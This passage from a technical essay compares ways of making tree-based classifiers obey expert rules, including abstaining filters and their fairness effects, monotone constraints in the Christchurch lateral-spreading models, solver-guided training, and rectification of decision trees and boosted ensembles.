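A filter can also lower the average error rate while raising it for a particular group of people. Suppose a model is wrong about 90 of 900 people in a large group and 40 of 100 in a small one, and a filter rejects everyone the model is unsure about. The filter accepts 760 people from the large group, and the model is wrong about 10 of them. It accepts 50 from the small group, including 30 the model is confidently wrong about. The overall error rate falls from 13% to 4.9%, but the small group's rises from 40% to 60%.

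These numbers are invented, but the effect is real. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) calls it an insidious failure because average accuracy generally improves, so the filter can seem to work well. The paper also found that refusing uncertain cases can work well if the model starts out equally accurate for every group. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) attributes the problem to uncertainty being concentrated in under-represented groups.

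*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) tested a random forest that predicts whether people have high incomes. Refusing uncertain cases improved its performance, but the share of high earners it missed still differed by up to 40 percentage points between demographic groups, with the largest gap between white men and black women. A second method refused cases that looked unfair as well as uncertain ones. It improved performance slightly less, but could make the groups' error rates nearly equal when allowed to refuse more people.

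Refusals may also be uneven across groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predict how pupils will answer questions, set to refuse about 20% of cases. They refused 19% to 22% of cases for each gender, but 15% to 18% for pupils in years 5 to 8 and 22% to 29% for those in years 9 to 11. According to the paper, this isn't unfair, because no group is refused more often than the difficulty of its cases warrants. Equal refusal rates would require a separate threshold for each age group.

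*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* proposes refusing a case only when the data contain enough evidence against both possible answers. Under this rule, a small group doesn't face more refusals merely because it is small, but its members may get answers based on very little evidence.

Filters made of boxes can be even more unequal, since they often select people directly by age or income. A filter that blocks the racially unfair region in the three-tree loan model has to send everyone aged 50 or over with an income below 600, and nobody else, to a loan officer. Older, poorer applicants would then wait longer so that the model treats races equally, a trade-off that a better model would avoid.

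### The Christchurch earthquake models

However, a better model may be much less accurate. Kumar measured this for models of lateral spreading, in which an earthquake liquefies wet soil and the ground slides towards a river bank or other open edge. His data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, 42% of which spread. The models' four inputs are the depth of the groundwater, the distance to the nearest open edge, the slope, and the peak acceleration of the ground as a fraction of gravity (g). He wrote four rules.

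- Groundwater rule: predict no spreading if the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres.
- Shaking rule: stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk.
- Distance rule: predict no spreading if the open edge is more than 2.5 km away and the shaking is below 0.35 g.
- Flat-ground rule: the same as the distance rule, but only for slopes below 0.1%.

Any model that satisfies the distance rule also satisfies the flat-ground rule. Kumar included both to see whether violations persisted where spreading is least plausible.

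He trained XGBoost models and explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which add up one curve per input plus corrections for pairs of inputs. He also trained versions with monotone constraints, which force the output to move in only one direction as a chosen input increases.

| Model | Constrained inputs | Test accuracy | Rules satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | none | 82.5% | none |
| XGBoost | groundwater, distance, shaking | 69.3% | shaking |
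| EBM | none | 80.1% | none |
| EBM | shaking | 70.5% | shaking |
| EBM | all four | 67.2% | shaking, distance, flat ground |

The fully constrained EBM breaks the groundwater rule, though barely, giving a 50.3% chance of spreading at a groundwater depth of 5.003 metres. A monotone constraint can't guarantee the rule because it controls the direction in which the output moves but doesn't keep it below a given level.

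Kumar trained 33 variants and checked the shaking rule on 120 sampled combinations of the other inputs. The constrained variants passed every check but were only 67% to 71% accurate, while the unconstrained ones were 74% to 84% accurate but failed nearly every check. No variant both satisfied all four rules and exceeded 80% accuracy. He formally checked the other rules only on representative models, and none of those satisfied all four.

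These losses are large, given that answering "no spreading" everywhere would be right for 58% of sites. Constraining the XGBoost model removed every violation of the shaking rule but created many wrong answers elsewhere, for a net increase of about 190 errors among the 1,459 test sites.

The constraint may reduce performance less in the next earthquake. All the sites shook in the same earthquake, so the strength of the shaking at a site partly indicates its location in the city. The unconstrained model may have used shaking strength as a stand-in for soil conditions missing from its inputs. That pattern would help on test sites from the same earthquake but not in another city. This is only a guess, and testing it would require data from a second earthquake.

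### Fixed answers for the earthquake rules

Kumar mentions limiting the model's output after training as a possible extension. We can work out much of the effect of this without running an experiment.

Only 4 training sites meet the conditions of the distance rule, and none spread. A check in front of the unconstrained XGBoost model could return "no spreading" whenever those conditions hold. The system would then satisfy the distance and flat-ground rules by definition. If test sites are similar, the check would affect about one of the 1,459, so accuracy would hardly change.

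The violations here also occupy a tiny region, a strip between 2.500 and 2.505 km from the open edge, on almost flat ground. Kumar ran the model on a grid of 1.6 billion points and found none, while the solver found one in 0.19 seconds. Giving up 13 points of accuracy to remove a strip 5 metres wide would make little sense.

A fixed answer would enforce the groundwater rule too. How much accuracy it would lose depends on how many sites with deep groundwater actually spread, which an engineer can count in the data. If many did, the rule would be doubtful. With both fixed answers, the model with 82.5% accuracy would satisfy three of the four rules and stay nearly as accurate. The fully constrained EBM also satisfies three, with 67.2% accuracy.

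The missing rule is the shaking rule, which compares two inputs and applies throughout the domain, so a fixed answer in a small region would not enforce it. A wrapper could run the model at the given level of shaking and at every lower level, then return the highest output. This would satisfy the rule, but it would also change predictions at ordinary sites. Since all 120 sampled combinations showed violations, accuracy would probably fall here as well.

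### What monotone constraints cost elsewhere

The Christchurch result isn't typical of monotone constraints. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) compared constrained and unconstrained boosted trees on five datasets for predicting whether borrowers default or companies go bankrupt. The comparison used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. The last column averages the relative loss in AUC over three software libraries.

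| Data | Training records | Constrained inputs | Loss in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% |
| Polish companies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3%, within the margin of error |

Koklev concludes that constraints often reduce performance only slightly, especially with large datasets. That seems right for most of these results, but AUC understates the loss in the Polish one. Only 4.7% of the Polish companies went bankrupt, and performance fell by 14% to 16% on a measure that focuses on the bankruptcies.

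The choice of constraints probably explains much of the contrast with Christchurch. Koklev checked each direction against the training data and left an input unconstrained if the evidence was mixed. Kumar constrained shaking on physical grounds, although the unconstrained models had learned a different pattern from the data. His models also had only four inputs, so they had little other data from which to recover the lost information. The sizes of the losses aren't directly comparable, because AUC and accuracy are different measures.

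### Retraining on the failures

Monotone constraints can express only one kind of property. The obvious alternative is to add the failing inputs to the training data with correct answers and retrain. This needs no special software, but it doesn't guarantee that the new model will get those inputs right. Coste-Marquis and Marquis (2023), in *Rectifying Binary Classifiers*, point out that even a retrained decision tree can easily get the added example wrong again. Retraining can also change answers unrelated to the failure.

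In the two-tree model, correcting the output in one region can change it in another. If training raised tree 1's −1 leaf to 1 and changed nothing else, the model would no longer violate the original property. But inputs with x1 at 7 or above also reach that leaf, so their output would rise from 1 to 3. If 1 was the right answer for them, the repair would fix 12% of the input space by area but introduce errors in another 12%.

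In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) put a solver inside the training loop. One of their models detects web pages that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. More background processes should never make a page look less suspicious.

1. Check whether the model satisfies the property. If it does, stop.
2. Otherwise, take the counterexample, such as a page with one background process that scores higher than the same page with three.
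3. Train for one more round, with the constraint that the first page's score can't exceed the second's.
4. Check again.

The loop can handle properties that monotone constraints can't express. For example, if the model gives a page at least a 98% probability of being malicious, changing features that are easy to fake must not make the model classify it as harmless. A model for detecting Twitter spam accounts satisfied five properties at once. Its true positive rate was 5.4% lower than that of an ordinary XGBoost model, which satisfied none, and its false positive rate was 0.1% higher. The verified model therefore misses more spam when nobody is trying to fool it, but it blocks certain ways of evading it. It is also an ensemble of logical rules rather than ordinary trees, so engineers can't simply apply the loop to an XGBoost model they already have.

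### Repairing the trees directly

Coste-Marquis and Marquis instead edit a trained classifier to follow an expert's rule, a process they call rectification. The new model returns "yes" if the rule requires it, or if the old model returned "yes" and the rule doesn't require "no". The edit changes only the answers that contradict the rule. They prove that for yes-or-no classifiers only one method of correction meets their conditions, and that this method runs in reasonable time for decision trees, random forests and boosted trees.

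The repair can't introduce an error unless the rule is wrong, but it leaves every other error in place. In the paper's example, a bank's model grants loans to people with high incomes who have never repaid a loan, and to people with debts and low incomes. An employee adds one rule that grants a loan to anyone with a low income and no debts, and another that refuses anyone who has never repaid a loan. Where the rules conflict, the model keeps its old answer. The repaired model lends to everyone with a low income who has repaid a loan. It refuses everyone with a high income, even those who have repaid a loan, because neither rule covers people with high incomes who have repaid one.

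Rectification gives the same answers as a fixed-answer check in front of the model, but it builds the rule into the trees. Nobody can then run the model without the rule, and a solver can check both together. Software support is limited. According to PyXAI's *Rectification for Boosted Trees*, the library can rectify decision trees and random forests, but its methods for boosted trees are still under development.

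With boosted trees, we can get the same effect more simply because the model sums its trees' outputs. We can give the two-tree model a third tree that outputs 2 where x1 is from 4 to 7 and x2 is at least 6, and 0 everywhere else. This raises the failing output from −1 to 1 and changes no other output.

The same trick would produce an earthquake model that satisfies all four rules. The constrained XGBoost model already satisfies the shaking rule, so it needs only two more trees. One subtracts a number larger than the model's highest possible output when the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres, and the other does so when the distance rule's conditions hold. Neither new tree's output falls as shaking increases, and Kumar proved that a sum of such trees can't fall either. Accuracy should stay close to 69.3%, unless many sites with deep groundwater did spread. Kumar didn't try this, but only the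 accuracy would need an experiment.

*Fairness-guided SMT-based Rectification of Decision Trees and Random Forests* (2020) uses a solver to search for a repair that makes the rates at which different groups get a favourable answer similar enough. If a repair exists, the method finds one that changes the model's behaviour by at most a chosen multiple of the smallest change that would work. A filter has no single failing region to block here, because the requirement concerns whole groups.

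Many small repairs can also make a model unwieldy. Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues (2026), in *A Rectification-Based Approach for Distilling Boosted Trees into Decision Trees*, correct a single decision tree whenever it disagrees with a more accurate boosted model. They find conditions that guarantee the boosted model's answer, then make the tree give that answer wherever the conditions hold. In their loan example, the two models disagree on three kinds of applicant, and correcting the tree for one of them also fixes a second. Each correction reduces the number of disagreements, but the tree can grow exponentially in the worst case.

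After any change to the model, the engineer should check all the properties again, including those that held before. Comparing the old and new models' errors on each slice of the held-out records can reveal new wrong answers that no property covers.

### Choosing a remedy

A fixed answer or an extra tree is the best choice when the failing region contains few real inputs and someone knows the right answer there, as with the distance rule. If nobody knows the right answer, the filter should refuse those inputs, as long as the fallback does better than the model after accounting for the fallback's drawbacks. Refusal may also be the only option when a supplier controls the model.

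Changing the model becomes more worthwhile as more real inputs fall in the region, because refusals cost money for as long as the system runs. At 20 dollars per case, refusing 5% of 100,000 applications a year costs 100,000 dollars. A bank could spend part of that on collecting labelled examples from the region and retraining. It should also lean towards retraining if the refusals fall mainly on one group. However, if the inputs lack the necessary information, more examples won't help, and the developers need to add an input that supplies it or keep refusing.

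For a property that compares inputs across the whole domain, constraints during training are usually the simplest remedy. Developers can easily train the model with and without them and measure the loss. If the loss is as large as in Christchurch, they should find out whether the data or the rule is misleading before they accept the loss. When single-input constraints can't express the property, they can try training with a solver in the loop, or add trees that correct the remaining violations.

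An engineer can also block inputs from a dangerous region now and then retrain the model over the following months, keeping the old model and its filter in use until the new model passes the same checks.
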